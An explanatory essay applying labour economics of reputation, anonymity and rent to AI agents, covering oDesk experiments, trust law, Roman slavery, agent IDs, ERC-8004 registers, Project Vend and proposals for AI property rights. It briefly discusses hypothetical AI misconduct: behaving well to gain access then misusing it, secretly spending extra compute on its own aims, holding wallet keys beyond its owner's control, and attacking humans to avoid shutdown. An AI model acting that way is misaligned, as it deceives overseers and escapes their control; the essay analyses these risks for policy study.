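Employers in the model pay in advance, so the manager's only reason to work hard is the effect on her later wages. She can't fool them by working hard, since they expect it and subtract it, but if she slacks they will mistake her laziness for a lack of ability. How much this matters to her depends on how much they still have to learn. If ability drifts over time, so that they never finish learning about it, an extra £1 of output eventually brings her

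β(1 − μ) / (1 − βμ)

in later wages. Here β is today's value of £1 paid next period, and μ is the weight employers leave on their old estimate. With β at 0.9 and μ at 0.5, she gets about 82p. If employers are surer of her and μ is 0.9, she gets about 47p. If she works anonymously, she gets nothing.

So anonymity hurts the employer in two ways in this model. He can't tell which manager to hire again, and the manager has less reason to try. Real workers have other reasons to try, such as pride or a boss who can see them, so the second problem is probably smaller in practice than the model implies. It may be smaller still for an AI, whose effort comes from its training and instructions rather than hopes of a better wage. The first problem applies fully to AI, because a dairy that can't tell one AI from another can't go back to the one that did good work.

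### Hiring 952 people at random

The benefit of a good reputation is hard to measure because people who have one are often better workers. Pallais (2013), in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, avoided this problem by giving work records to people chosen at random. She advertised ten-hour data-entry jobs on oDesk, an online marketplace for freelance work, and 3,767 people applied asking for $3 an hour or less. She hired 952 of them at random and used oDesk's data to compare their later careers on the site with those of the other 2,815.

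Everyone who did the work received a public score from one to five. For half of the hired group, the comment beside a good score said only that the person had been a pleasure to work with. In the other half, workers who scored at least four received a comment that also reported their speed and accuracy, and whether they had met the deadline and followed instructions. About 18 per cent of those she hired never logged any hours or returned the file. They received no score, but she still counted them with their groups.

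Being hired and given the bland comment helped newcomers to oDesk. Over the next two months, 30 per cent of the newcomers Pallais hired found another job on the site, compared with 12 per cent of those Pallais didn't hire. The newcomers Pallais hired earned $27 on average, and the others earned $10. People who had worked on oDesk before gained nothing measurable from another job and bland comment, presumably because employers could already see their earlier jobs.

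The detailed comment, by contrast, mainly helped experienced workers. Compared with the bland comment, it raised their average earnings from $101 to $187 and the share who found work from 53 to 69 per cent. Newcomers did about as well with either comment. Pallais suggested that employers may have been closer to undecided about hiring experienced workers, so a few facts about deadlines could change their decision. More of the experienced workers also scored high enough to receive the detailed comment.

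Most of the difference between the hired workers and the others must have come from the record rather than from skills learned on the job. The hired workers spent only 7.6 hours on it on average, and Pallais gave them no training. Both halves of the group did the same task, so practice can't explain why the fuller comment helped experienced workers. The timing is stronger evidence. As soon as people started work, their oDesk profiles showed that they had been hired, but the scores did not appear until nine to eleven days later. During the week of the job, the hired workers sent more applications than the others but were no more likely to find work elsewhere. They were more likely to find it in the first week after the scores appeared, and their skill can hardly have changed much in those few days.

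The record hurt some workers. Among those who scored four or five, a comment revealing a missed deadline lowered earnings over the next two months by $35 on average, while a comment revealing that the worker had met the deadline raised them by $24. The bland comment did not reveal that its recipients had been equally late. A worker who expects to do badly therefore has a reason to prefer anonymity, and the developer of a poor AI might have the same reason.

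These workers' standing was a retained gain, since the average benefit of being hired grew from about $20 after two months to about $66 after six. It was also institutional, because oDesk required employers to leave a score, posted it automatically, and let workers remove it only if they returned their pay. If oDesk had shown the scores to nobody, the same ten hours of typing would presumably have done little for the workers' prospects. Unlike the dairy's plant manager, employers on oDesk never met the workers, so almost all of a worker's standing was in her profile.

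Employers benefited too. After the experiment, total employment rose in the job categories where Pallais had hired most heavily, relative to other categories, while average wages fell. She estimated, under assumptions she considered plausible, that the gains to the market exceeded the cost of the experiment, even though nobody used the data the workers entered. This is some evidence that hiding who did the work would hurt buyers, at least if they can't otherwise tell which workers are good.

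### Getting the first job

Pallais created records for workers who might otherwise have waited a long time to earn them. Ahmed, Tirmazee and Wu (2025), in *Beliefs, Reputation, and Barriers to Entry in Online Labor Markets*, call this problem a "reputation trap", in which newcomers need a reputation to get jobs but need jobs to build one. On the large freelancing site they studied, 44 per cent of data-entry workers in Bangladesh, India and Pakistan had never completed a job, and vacancies drew an average of 64 applications.

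A newcomer could get around this by charging less at first, but only 17 per cent of inexperienced applicants bid below the employer's stated budget. Many feared that a low price would make employers expect poor work. To test whether this fear was justified, Ahmed and colleagues invented four freelancers, two with no job history and two with histories that took about three months to build. They then sent 2,812 applications to 703 jobs, half at the full budget and half at 80 per cent of it.

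Employers replied far more often to freelancers with histories. But a low bid made employers more likely to look at an application and reply, and it helped newcomers more than veterans. Ahmed and colleagues roughly estimated that newcomers who always bid low would earn twice as much in their first year as those who always asked for the full budget. A newcomer can gain standing by accepting lower pay, much as Becker's trainee accepts a lower wage while she learns. The pay she gives up makes her net gain smaller than her reputation alone would suggest.

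In a second experiment, Ahmed and colleagues hired 481 real newcomers from 37 low- and middle-income countries and later told them about a better-paid job. Of those who received no extra information, 5.5 per cent bid below the job's budget. The share was 20.5 per cent among people who read that the employer would not judge quality by price, and 14.4 per cent among people who learned how well they had done on the first task. Only the better workers responded to learning how they had done. In a simulation, a typical newcomer who tried to learn by trial and error how employers respond to low bids needed about 200 applications and $290 in fees, a quarter of a year's income in a low-income country.

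These experiments measured replies to applications and what workers chose to bid, so they don't show how much low bidding would help if every newcomer did it. But they do show that standing can be only loosely tied to a person. Employers preferred the veterans because their profiles listed finished jobs and good ratings, even though no real freelancer had those careers.

### Sharing the credit

A name on the work isn't always enough to earn standing, because several people may have signed it. *Gender Differences in Recognition for Group Work* (Sarsons, Gërxhani and colleagues, 2021) studied 613 economists who came up for tenure, a permanent academic post, at leading American departments between 1985 and 2014. Men and women had published about the same number of papers when they were considered, but 73 per cent of the men received tenure, compared with 52 per cent of the women.

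Sarsons and colleagues found that men and women who wrote mostly alone had similar chances of tenure, after allowing for the quality of their papers. But one more co-authored paper was associated with a 7.4 per cent increase in a man's probability of tenure and only a 4.7 per cent increase in a woman's. The gap was much smaller for women who wrote with other women. They calculated that this difference in credit for joint work could account for roughly 40 per cent of the overall gap in tenure rates.

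Curricula vitae can't rule out that the women had contributed less to papers they wrote with men, so Sarsons and colleagues also ran two experiments. In the first, they showed people the combined quiz score of a man and a woman and asked them to predict how each would do on later quizzes. When the subject was one that people associate with men, they predicted that the woman would do worse, apparently because they assumed the man had supplied more of the score. When the subject was one that people associate with women, they gave the two equal credit, although women in fact did better on it. Telling them so corrected that mistake but didn't change their predictions for the subject associated with men. In the second experiment, human-resources staff also gave women less credit for good group results, largely because of what they believed about men's and women's abilities.

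In Holmström's terms, employers can't tell from a joint result which partner's ability they should rate more highly, so they rely on what they already think of each partner. Two coauthors can do equal shares of the work on a paper and gain different standing from it. If we count standing as a gain from producing, the size of that gain depends partly on the prejudices of whoever reads the record. People who read a report written jointly by an engineer and an AI will likewise have to guess how much credit each deserves, and they may guess wrong.

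### Pen-names, ghostwriters and firms for sale

A pseudonym can build a reputation as well as a real name can. William Gosset, who worked for the brewer Guinness, published his statistical papers as "Student" because the company didn't let its staff publish under their own names. Statisticians still use Student's t-test. People who wrote to Gosset knew who he was and respected him, but most readers knew him only as Student. He could have used Student's reputation in a job application only by breaking Guinness's rule.

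J. K. Rowling deliberately gave up her standing in 2013, when she published a crime novel as Robert Galbraith. The book sold modestly until a newspaper revealed that she had written it, then became a bestseller within days. The novel had the full benefit of her skill from the start, but it didn't benefit from her standing until readers knew it was hers.

Ghostwriters go further and let someone else take the credit. They can still gain standing if a few editors and agents know what they did. J. R. Moehringer's name isn't on the cover of *Open*, Andre Agassi's memoir, but people in publishing knew that he had written it with Agassi, and he later wrote Prince Harry's *Spare*. If a ghostwriter's contract forbids her to tell even editors and agents, she is in the same position as the engineer whose consultancy won't let her mention the dairy.

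Names can also be sold. Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, modelled a firm whose only asset is its name, which summarises its past performance. Customers can't see when the firm changes owners, so a retiring owner can sell the name, and the buyer inherits a reputation for someone else's work. Tadelis found no equilibrium in which only good firms buy good names. In *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (2001), he showed that the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure, so the current owner still has some reason to do good work.

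Selling names may also change when a producer gets her reward. In Marvel and Ye's model (*Trademark Sales, Entry, and the Value of Reputation*, 2008), successful firms receive the full value of their reputation when they sell their trademark but earn a smaller premium for good work while they are still in business. If they prefer to have money sooner, they are all worse off than if nobody could sell a name. When starting a firm is expensive, a ban on such sales makes society better off.

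If the engineer built a business under her own name through twenty years of good work and then sold it, the buyer could send out a less able engineer under that name for a while. She couldn't sell her skill this way, so standing is much easier than skill to separate from the person who earned it.

### Contacts after the job

A contact requires each person to recognize the other. The engineer has to know who runs maintenance at the dairy's other sites, and the head of maintenance has to know the engineer, or at least remember that someone good came about the pump. If a consultancy put its own name on every report and sent a different engineer each time, the head of maintenance would call the consultancy. The engineer would still know who to call, but she would have to explain who she was.

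Employers often try to keep such contacts with a non-solicitation agreement, which forbids someone who leaves from approaching the firm's clients for a set period, such as a year. If the engineer rings the head of maintenance, she breaks the contract, but the head of maintenance may still be free to ring her. Some employers therefore add a non-dealing clause, which bars her from working for the client even if the client calls first. American courts have disagreed about whether announcing a new job on a website where old clients will see it counts as soliciting them.

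English courts enforce agreements that keep former employees from dealing with a firm's customers, if the agreements go no further than the firm reasonably needs to protect its connections with those customers. California's courts are much less willing to enforce them. In 2008 the state's Supreme Court refused to enforce an agreement that would have kept a tax manager from serving or soliciting certain clients of his former firm, Arthur Andersen. The same contact can therefore add more to a producer's power in California than in England.

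An AI without a memory store loses its record of a contact when the session ends. If it has a store, whoever controls the store can give the contact's phone number to another AI. The head of maintenance may want to deal with the same AI again, and some users become attached to a particular model. But when she gets in touch with the company, she may reach a new session that has no record of her. For practical purposes the company has the contact, much as the consultancy would.

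### The name on the AI

People who praise an AI usually praise a product, such as ChatGPT or Claude, or the company that makes it. The developer owns the product's name, decides which model runs under it and can retire the name. When Cursor built its Composer models from the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, customers who liked the results had reason to think well of Composer, whatever Kimi had contributed. This is close to ghostwriting, except that a human ghostwriter can tell an agent about the work, which a set of weights could not do.

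Tadelis's assumption that customers can't see a change of owner also fits AI fairly well. A developer can put a new model behind an old name, and customers may not notice until the work gets better or worse. Chan, Kolt and colleagues noted in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described the system. A developer could therefore sell the work of a cheap model for some time on the reputation of an expensive one.

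Even if the developer owns the name, it still affects what the AI can do. A dairy that trusts the name may hand over passwords more readily and check the AI's work less. Every copy of the model benefits from this trust, including copies that have never fixed a pump, and one copy's blunder can hurt them all. The engineer's good work at the dairy, by contrast, helps her colleagues only if they share a firm's name. A session keeps none of this standing, but the next one may get the same access because of what earlier ones did. To the dairy, this looks much like dealing with a worker whose reputation has grown.

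Removing the name would stop this. If the dairy received each repair from an unlabelled AI, no model could carry trust from one job to the next, and the dairy would have to judge each job by the work itself. An AI with a slightly wrong goal couldn't gain access by behaving well for a year and then misuse it. The proposal also looks more practical for AI than for people, because an independent laboratory can run a model on a thousand broken pumps before anyone hires it, while a buyer can't hire a thousand copies of an engineer to see how often she gets it right. Test results could then largely replace a reputation.

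They can't do all of it without some form of identification. Chan and colleagues pointed out that a certificate is useful only if the user can tell that it belongs to the agent she is using. The dairy would have to know that the AI opening its valves is the one that passed, which requires at least a label such as "approved for pumps".

### Identifiers and accountability

Anonymity also makes it harder to find out who is responsible when something goes wrong. Chan and colleagues proposed giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, by which they meant roughly one user's chat session. The ID would include a unique string identifying the system and the instance, along with information such as safety certificates and past incidents. They compared it to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up that aircraft's maintenance and accident history.

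In one of their examples, someone has an AI agent create several others to make scam phone calls. The telephone company records each agent's ID, which links that agent to the one that created it. When victims complain, the police can follow the links to the original agent and its user. In another, a shopping agent starts to flood websites with faulty requests. Any one website could block it, but it would move on to others. If the agent has an ID, the websites can all report the same agent to the company that runs it.

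Chan and colleagues wanted limited trials first, mainly where AI systems make large payments or contact people. They thought services should still admit systems without IDs, perhaps at a slower rate. They also warned that an ID kept active for a long time could reveal a lot about its user, and that advertisers or governments could single out particular agents to influence. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that someone could steal an ID, and an innocent user might then get the blame.

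Most of the information Chan and colleagues suggested for an ID would help people assign blame. But an empty list of incidents after ten thousand jobs is also an excellent reference. They observed that people might hesitate to lend an ID because the borrower could do lasting "reputational damage" to it, which assumes that an ID has a reputation to lose. So it is hard to give an agent a lasting record of its failures without also letting it build up a record of success.

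Later proposals have made such records more explicit. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) traces a series of standards for agents that trade with one another. x402, introduced in May 2025, lets software pay for data or computing over the web. ERC-8004, proposed that August, sets out public registers of agents' identities and the feedback they receive. It runs on blockchains, public ledgers kept by many computers at once. ERC-8183, proposed in February 2026, covers paid jobs in which the client's money stays locked until an evaluator approves the work.

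Gatta and colleagues asked when a good reputation would keep such an agent honest. Their reasoning comes down to a comparison. The agent, or whoever controls it, gains by cheating if

X > (V − V₀) + K

where X is what it can take by cheating once, V is the future income it can expect with its present record, V₀ is what it can expect after starting again, and K is the direct cost of starting again. Suppose V is $50,000 and K is $1,000. If the agent can soon rebuild its record, so that V₀ is $45,000, cheating pays whenever it can take more than $6,000. If rebuilding is slow and V₀ is only $10,000, it has to take more than $41,000. But a better record also brings larger jobs, and so more to steal. Gatta and colleagues therefore consider making agents put down a deposit that they lose if they cheat, although this makes honest work more expensive as well.

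A new name that is easy to get is thus nearly as good as anonymity for someone who wants to avoid blame. The usual defence is to distrust newcomers, who then have to "pay their dues", in the words of *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026). The data-entry workers faced the same distrust, which affects honest newcomers as well as cheats who have changed their names.

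ERC-8004 has so far given many agents names but little standing. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined its registers on three blockchains from their launch in early 2026 until 13 May. More than 170,000 agents had registered, but only between 3 and 15 per cent, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file and at least one working service. An agent's owner can't rate it from the account that owns it, but can open other accounts to do so. Fabricating or destroying a reputation cost a median of about 5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains. Xiong and colleagues flagged well over half the reviewers on each blockchain as showing signs of coordinated fake reviewing. After they removed the suspect reviews, 87 per cent of rated agents on Base, one of the three blockchains, had no valid feedback left.

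An ERC-8004 identity is also a token that its owner can transfer. Since the feedback refers to the token's number, a buyer would get the agent's record too. Tadelis assumed that customers can't see such a sale. Here customers can see it on the ledger if they think to check, but the ledger doesn't show whether the new owner has replaced the model.

*Anduin* (2026) would rate agents by the payments they have already received, so that faking a history would cost money. Other proposals tie agents to people. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that registers many identities and uses them to vouch for itself. It proposes linking every identity to a verified human, so that others can see when many agents belong to one owner. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) calls for each agent to have a permanent identifier and a named human who answers for it.

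Tying agents to people could provide accountability without giving the AI much standing. Each job could have its own identifier, which the authorities could trace to the company or person responsible but the next customer couldn't use to look up earlier jobs. A dairy whose plant was flooded by an agent could find out whom to sue, and the agent would still start its next job without a record. The company would keep the reputation, as it mostly does now. This would work best for short jobs, badly for an agent that runs for months under one identifier, and not at all for one whose owner nobody can find. Customers would also object, because they would want to know whether the agent had flooded a plant before, and a developer who told them might win their business.

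### Recognising an AI without a label

Even without an identifier, people might recognise an AI by the way it works. The plant manager might notice that the best maintenance reports always begin with a table and mention the brackets. In Rowling's case, the newspaper had experts compare the novel with her other books by computer before naming her, and the comparison pointed to her. But the newspaper already had a tip that she was the author, and using style to confirm a suspicion is easier than using it to pick one writer out of thousands.

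Recognition alone wouldn't give an AI standing either. A manager might see that two reports came from the same AI and still treat the second as he would any other. For the AI to gain standing, the quality of the first report would have to change how he treats the second. For instance, he might skip a check because the first report was good. He would also have to do this because he connects the two reports, not because the first raised his opinion of AI in general.

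An experiment could separate these. Researchers would give several hundred plant managers two unlabelled reports each, a few weeks apart, and decide at random whether the first was good or poor. For half the managers, the same model would write both reports, and for the rest a different model would write the second. The researchers would record how many checks each manager made before acting on the second report, and how much access he gave the AI. If a good first report made managers more trusting only when the same model had written both, the model would have gained standing without a name. If a good first report raised trust equally in both groups, the managers would have changed their minds about AI reports generally.

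A further group could receive reports that another program had rewritten in a single house style. If managers in that group still put more trust in a model that had served them well, they would be recognising its habits of diagnosis. Those are harder to disguise than its prose, because developers would have to change how the AI does the job. The researchers should also repeat the test with AI systems in place of the managers, since software may notice patterns that people miss and more and more of the customers are software.

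## Whether a producer can be left with no earnings

The engineer's fee is easier to trace than her reputation, because the dairy must pay it into someone's account. A different contract could send the whole fee to her employer, but people who expect to gain nothing may turn a job down or do it badly. Economists have worked out when a buyer does better by leaving the producer some profit.

### A repair worth 14

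Suppose another pump breaks and the repair is worth £1,400 to the dairy. It will cost a contractor either £400 or £800, depending on which parts she already has in her van. The two costs are equally likely, and only she knows which it is. The dairy makes her one offer, and she accepts if it covers her cost.

If the dairy offers 8, she always accepts, and the dairy nets 6. If it offers 4, she accepts only when her cost is 4, so the dairy nets 10 half the time and nothing the other half, or 5 on average. The dairy therefore offers 8, and a contractor whose cost is 4 earns 4 more than her cost. Economists call this surplus an information rent, because she gets it only while the dairy can't see her cost.

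Asking the contractor her cost won't help, since a low-cost contractor who expects the dairy to believe her will say 8. A more complicated offer doesn't help either. For example, the dairy could let her choose between doing the job for 6 and tossing a coin for the chance to do it for 8. A low-cost contractor gains 2 on average either way, so a few pence more would persuade her to take the 6, while a high-cost one would toss the coin. The dairy would net 8 from a low-cost contractor and an average of 3 from a high-cost one. That averages 5.5, which is less than the 6 it would net by simply paying 8.

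A buyer can refuse to pay the rent, but some worthwhile jobs will then go undone. If the repair is worth only 10, the dairy nets 2 by offering 8 and an average of 3 by offering 4, so it offers 4. (The two offers are equally good when the repair is worth 12.) The contractor then makes no profit whatever her cost, but half the time nobody fixes the pump, even though the repair would be worth more than it cost.

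The example assumes that the cost is hidden, that the contractor is free to refuse, and that she looks after her own interests. If the dairy knew her cost, it would offer 4 whenever 4 was enough. If it could force her to work, it wouldn't even need to cover her costs. And if she cared more about candour than money, she would tell the dairy her cost and charge only that.

Competition also shrinks the rent. Suppose ten such contractors bid, and the lowest bidder gets the job at the second-lowest bid. The winner makes a profit only if she alone has a cost of 4, which happens less than 1 per cent of the time.

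She can take the rent in a form other than money. If the dairy pays her for two days and she can finish in one, she might spend the second in its workshop on a project of her own, and the invoice wouldn't show it.

### Savings that belonged to the master

A Roman slave couldn't refuse to work, and Roman law made everything he earned his master's property. Yet slaves ran a large share of Rome's businesses, and masters often let them manage a fund called a peculium, which could include money, stock and even other slaves. The master could legally take it back at any time, but in practice a shrewd slave could save from his dealings and eventually buy his freedom. A slave freed during his master's lifetime kept the peculium unless the master expressly withheld it.

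A master who sold a slave his freedom already owned the money the slave paid with, so he could have taken the savings and kept the slave. The usual explanation for why he didn't is that a slave who expected to lose his savings would never have built them up, and the master's business would have been run worse. Masters had other reasons to free slaves, including affection and the support that a freed slave owed his former owner. But those reasons don't explain why some masters let slaves leave with so much money that the freed slaves became richer than senators.

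The peculium also meant that a master could let a slave trade on his own judgement without risking the whole estate. Someone who lost money dealing with the slave could generally sue the master only for the value of the fund, unless the master had authorised the deal or profited from it.

In the American South, owners hired out enslaved carpenters, blacksmiths and other craftsmen, and usually took their wages. Frederick Douglass, who caulked ships in Baltimore, earned up to nine dollars a week and handed it to Hugh Auld, his master there. Auld sometimes gave him back six cents. In 1838 Auld let Douglass find his own work in return for a payment of three dollars a week. Many Southern states banned this arrangement, but owners used it anyway. Douglass had to buy his own food, clothes and tools, so he needed about six dollars a week in all, and he owed Auld the three dollars even if he found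 no work.

Douglass worked nights as well as days and managed to save a little. After a few months Auld ended the arrangement because Douglass had left the city without permission. Douglass escaped that September and went to New Bedford, Massachusetts, where the white caulkers refused to work beside him. He had kept his skill while slavery took nearly all his wages, but he needed other people's cooperation to earn anything from that skill.

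Owners treated other enslaved people very differently. In *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, Fenoaltea (1984) sought to explain this by comparing the advantages and drawbacks of supervision and pain with those of ordinary rewards. He argued that the balance depends on whether a job needs mainly effort or mainly care. An overseer can see at once whether a man is digging, and fear may make the man dig faster. It is harder to see whether a bookkeeper is checking her sums, and fear may make her worse at it. She also has more opportunity to do deliberate damage.

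Work that needed mainly effort often took the form of gang labour. The National Humanities Center describes how owners divided cultivation into simple tasks, which field hands performed in lock-step while an overseer or driver with a whip watched them. The driver could see how hard they worked and they couldn't refuse, so the owner didn't have to leave them any rent. A master could also stop an enslaved banker from refusing, but he couldn't see how carefully the banker chose loans. Fenoaltea used this difference to explain which slaves masters rewarded and freed in antiquity and in the New World. He also applied the model to free workers, for instance to explain why some industrial contracts rely on bonuses and others on penalties.

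The pattern could have other causes. Skilled slaves often lived in towns, where they could earn tips or plan an escape, so masters may have had to treat them better whatever the work required. Douglass's case also suggests that careful work doesn't always need much reward. He commanded the highest wages of any caulker in the yard while Auld was giving him back a few cents. But a badly caulked ship leaks, so employers could check that work more easily than a master could check a banker's. Fenoaltea's argument is most convincing for work that needs care but is hard to check.

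### A trustee's profit

Courts sometimes take profits from free people too. English law forbids a trustee, who manages property for somebody else's benefit, to make an unauthorised profit from the position. In *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held a lease on the profits of Romford market for a child. When the lease was about to end, the landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took it in his own name. Lord King, the Lord Chancellor, made him hand over the new lease and the profits, although the child could never have got the lease himself. Lord King admitted that it might seem hard that the trustee was the only person who couldn't have the lease. But he thought that if trustees could keep such leases, few would try hard to renew them for the people they served.

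Lord King was dealing with hidden effort, since the child could not tell whether the trustee had really pressed the landlord. The court took away the profit, which removed the trustee's reason to ask half-heartedly, so nobody had to find out how hard he had tried.

The rule is harsher when the profit comes from the agent's own skill. In *Boardman v Phipps*, a 1966 House of Lords case, a family trust owned 8,000 of the 30,000 shares in a poorly run textile company. Tom Boardman, the trust's solicitor, and Tom Phipps, one of the family, thought they could improve the company. The trust couldn't buy more shares without a court's approval, so the two men bought nearly all the rest with their own money. They had learned a good deal about the company while acting for the trust. They reorganised the company and sold some of its assets. The trust made about £47,000 and the two men made about £75,000.

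Another member of the family sued, and the Lords decided by three to two that the two men must give up their profit. Nobody disputed that they had acted honestly or that the trust had gained. The judges let them keep an allowance for their work and skill "on a liberal scale". So the law treated payment for skilled work differently from the profit it produced. In 1990 the Lords refused a similar allowance to a director of Guinness who had received £5.2 million for helping with a takeover, partly because they didn't want to encourage directors to put themselves in such a position.

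Boardman's case shows that a legal rule can take away most of a producer's earnings after he has done excellent work. But a solicitor who knew of the rule beforehand might not have risked his own money, and the trust would then not have gained its £47,000. The allowance for his skill reduces that danger, but it doesn't reward a large risk that turned out well. Trustees also have other reasons to do good work, such as fees set in advance and the wish to find more clients. Boardman also kept whatever he had learned about rescuing a textile company.

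### Which of these reasons apply to an AI

When the dairy buys a repair from a company that runs an AI, the company takes the contractor's place. Finding the fault may cost the company 4 or 8 in computing time, and the dairy can't see which. The company can decline the job and would like to make a profit, so the dairy may again do best to offer 8. But the company keeps the surplus, and the AI isn't party to the bargain.

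By the same reasoning, the company has little cause to pay its AI. The company can measure how much computing each job used and run the same job ten times to see how the cost varies. The AI may decline some requests, but it can't take its labour elsewhere, and the company can retrain it or switch to another model. The agents that repaired software or searched websites in the memory experiments received no wage either, so useful work doesn't always bring the worker money.

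In early 2025, Anthropic and the evaluation company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with the goal of making money. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payments. Willison's *Project Vend* reproduces part of the instructions, which told the model that it owned a vending machine and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. The model, which Anthropic nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers. It also kept notes on its balance and expected cash flow, because the shop's full history was too long for its context window.

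Claudius was bad at seeking profit. A customer offered it $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink. Claudius could have bought the six cans for $15, but it replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than they had cost and gave one away. It let customers talk it into discounts, announced that it would stop offering them, and resumed within days. Anthropic suspected that the model's training as a helpful assistant had made it agree to requests too readily.

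Claudius did better in the later phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). It ran on newer models, could see what it had paid for each item, and had to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI boss called Seymour Cash, and the number of discounts fell by about 80 per cent. But Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled refunds. Anthropic thought the shop might have made money despite Cash's management.

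Claudius does not seem much like the contractor who keeps quiet about her parts. It made more money once it had better tools and stricter procedures, even though it would get no share of the profits. So it did not obviously fit the assumption that producers are self-interested. If it was self-interested, it may have been too gullible to show it, since staff could talk it out of money it was supposed to be making.

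Future systems may be different. Anthropic warned that more capable AIs might have their own reasons to acquire resources without human oversight. An AI with a goal its developer didn't intend could find computing power useful, and the developer can more easily see how much computing a job used than how much it needed. If the AI could fix a fault in one hour but took two, it might spend the second hour on something else. The developer could catch this by comparing several models on the same job, unless they all used extra time in the same way. The extra computing would be a form of economic rent even though the AI wasn't paid, so a rule against paying AIs wouldn't prevent it.

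### A working budget and retained earnings

Claudius's balance was a working budget, money that a producer may spend only on the principal's job, rather than earnings it could keep. Claudius could use the shop's takings to buy more soft drinks, but it had no right to spend them on computing time for itself. It didn't own the shop, although its instructions called it an "owner", and Anthropic and Andon Labs could presumably close the shop whenever they wanted.

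Claudius also had less control over the money than its instructions suggested. In the first phase, its email tool couldn't send real emails, and Andon Labs secretly acted as the wholesaler. In the second, it could create payment links for customers, but it had no payment interface of its own and had to check with a human before buying anything. When it started negotiating an hourly wage with a colleague it wanted as a security officer, another colleague pointed out that it had no authority to hire people.

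A budget can still start to resemble earnings. If Anthropic let an AI run a shop for five years and never asked for the profits, the AI could build up a large fund and choose how to spend it, as long as it bought things a shop might plausibly buy. The Roman slave's peculium was also legally a budget. It was valuable to him because he expected that his master would leave it alone and that he could one day use it to buy something for himself. We should therefore ask how long an AI can hold its balance, what it is allowed to buy, and whether anyone will notice if it buys something else.

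The law on ownership is fairly clear. AI systems are currently property, and in most places they can't own anything because no law allows it. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine American state legislatures that have introduced or passed bills declaring that AI can't have consciousness, legal personhood or moral status. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah enacted theirs between 2022 and 2024.

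Tennessee appears to be the fourth state to enact such a law. The Regulatory Review still listed its bill as pending in late June 2026, but AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* counts it among the enacted laws, and AI Law Wiki (2026) reports that Governor Bill Lee signed it. The bill had passed the Senate 26–6 and the House 93–2, and unless Lee vetoed it, it would have become law by early May even without his signature.

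Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems nonsentient and prohibit them from obtaining legal personhood, and Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769* would deny them the status of a person or spouse. A second Missouri bill deals directly with earnings, because it would stop an AI from holding title to any property, including digital assets (Didonna, 2026, *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers*). It would also stop an AI from managing a company. This ban might matter because the legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that existing American law could let software control a limited liability company, which can own property.

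These laws determine who legally owns money, but an AI can spend money it doesn't own. Anyone who gives an agent a card number gives it some control over an account. Payment firms have tried to limit that control. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, has users sign a digital mandate that sets out what the agent may buy. Cryptocurrency can give an agent more control, because anyone with a wallet's private key can move the money in it. If an agent had the only copy of the key, its owner couldn't move the money even if a Missouri court ruled that it belonged to the owner.

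For safety purposes, such an agent would have retained earnings even though it owned no money. A company could prevent this by keeping the key itself or requiring a second signature for every payment. That would slow down an agent that makes thousands of small purchases a day, so companies will be tempted to let it make payments below a set limit without approval. Those payments could still add up to a large sum, since ten thousand payments of £5 come to £50,000.

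### Paying an AI to cooperate

Some scholars think it would be a mistake to leave capable AIs with nothing. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein (2026) argue that future AIs should have the right to make contracts, hold property and sue people who wrong them, because these rights would make people safer. They have in mind AIs at least as capable as people, with goals that differ somewhat from ours. Their argument doesn't depend on whether an AI is conscious or deserves anything.

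At present, they point out, an AI's owner may take whatever it earns, break any promise to share the proceeds, and delete it for disobeying. An AI with the wrong goals can expect its owner to shut it down or reprogram it, and either would stop it from pursuing those goals. So it has reason to strike first, and people who realise this have reason to strike before it does. Salib and Goldstein illustrate this with the following payoffs:

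| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans leave AI alone** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Humans get more by attacking whatever the AI does, and the AI gets more by attacking whatever humans do. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked. A treaty wouldn't prevent this, because whichever side broke it would leave the other with no court in which to sue.

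Courts can enforce small contracts, though. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and a court could award damages if either side failed to deliver. In the paper's example, a sale leaves each party with 3 instead of 1. The largest payoff from attacking is 5,000, but an attack can happen only once, while the parties can trade repeatedly. At 3 a sale, it takes 1,667 sales to exceed that payoff, and Salib and Goldstein expect billions of agreements. Contracts would be worthless to an AI that couldn't keep what it was owed, so they also propose property rights for AIs, but they see no need for political rights such as voting.

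A Roman master could take back a slave's peculium, the property he let the slave manage, whereas the proposal would let an AI keep its earnings permanently. The slave worked hard because he expected his master not to take the peculium, and Salib and Goldstein doubt that an AI could rely on such restraint. They also think a right not to be shut down wouldn't be enough on its own, because it would help the AI only at people's expense, and people would have reason to withdraw it later. Trade gives both sides something to lose, and it makes punishment possible, since a court can fine an AI that has money but can't do much to one that already expects deletion.

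Trade doesn't make peace certain, even in Salib and Goldstein's model. Once both sides can trade, each does best to cooperate if it expects the other to, and to attack if it expects an attack. They therefore recommend granting the rights early, before any AI is dangerous. People could take everything a weak AI produces, so sharing the proceeds would show that they meant to cooperate.

Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* bases its case for AI property and contract rights on economic growth. *Against Coercion* (2026) goes further than Salib and Goldstein and would give an AI inalienable ownership of its weights and the computing resources it needs to exist.

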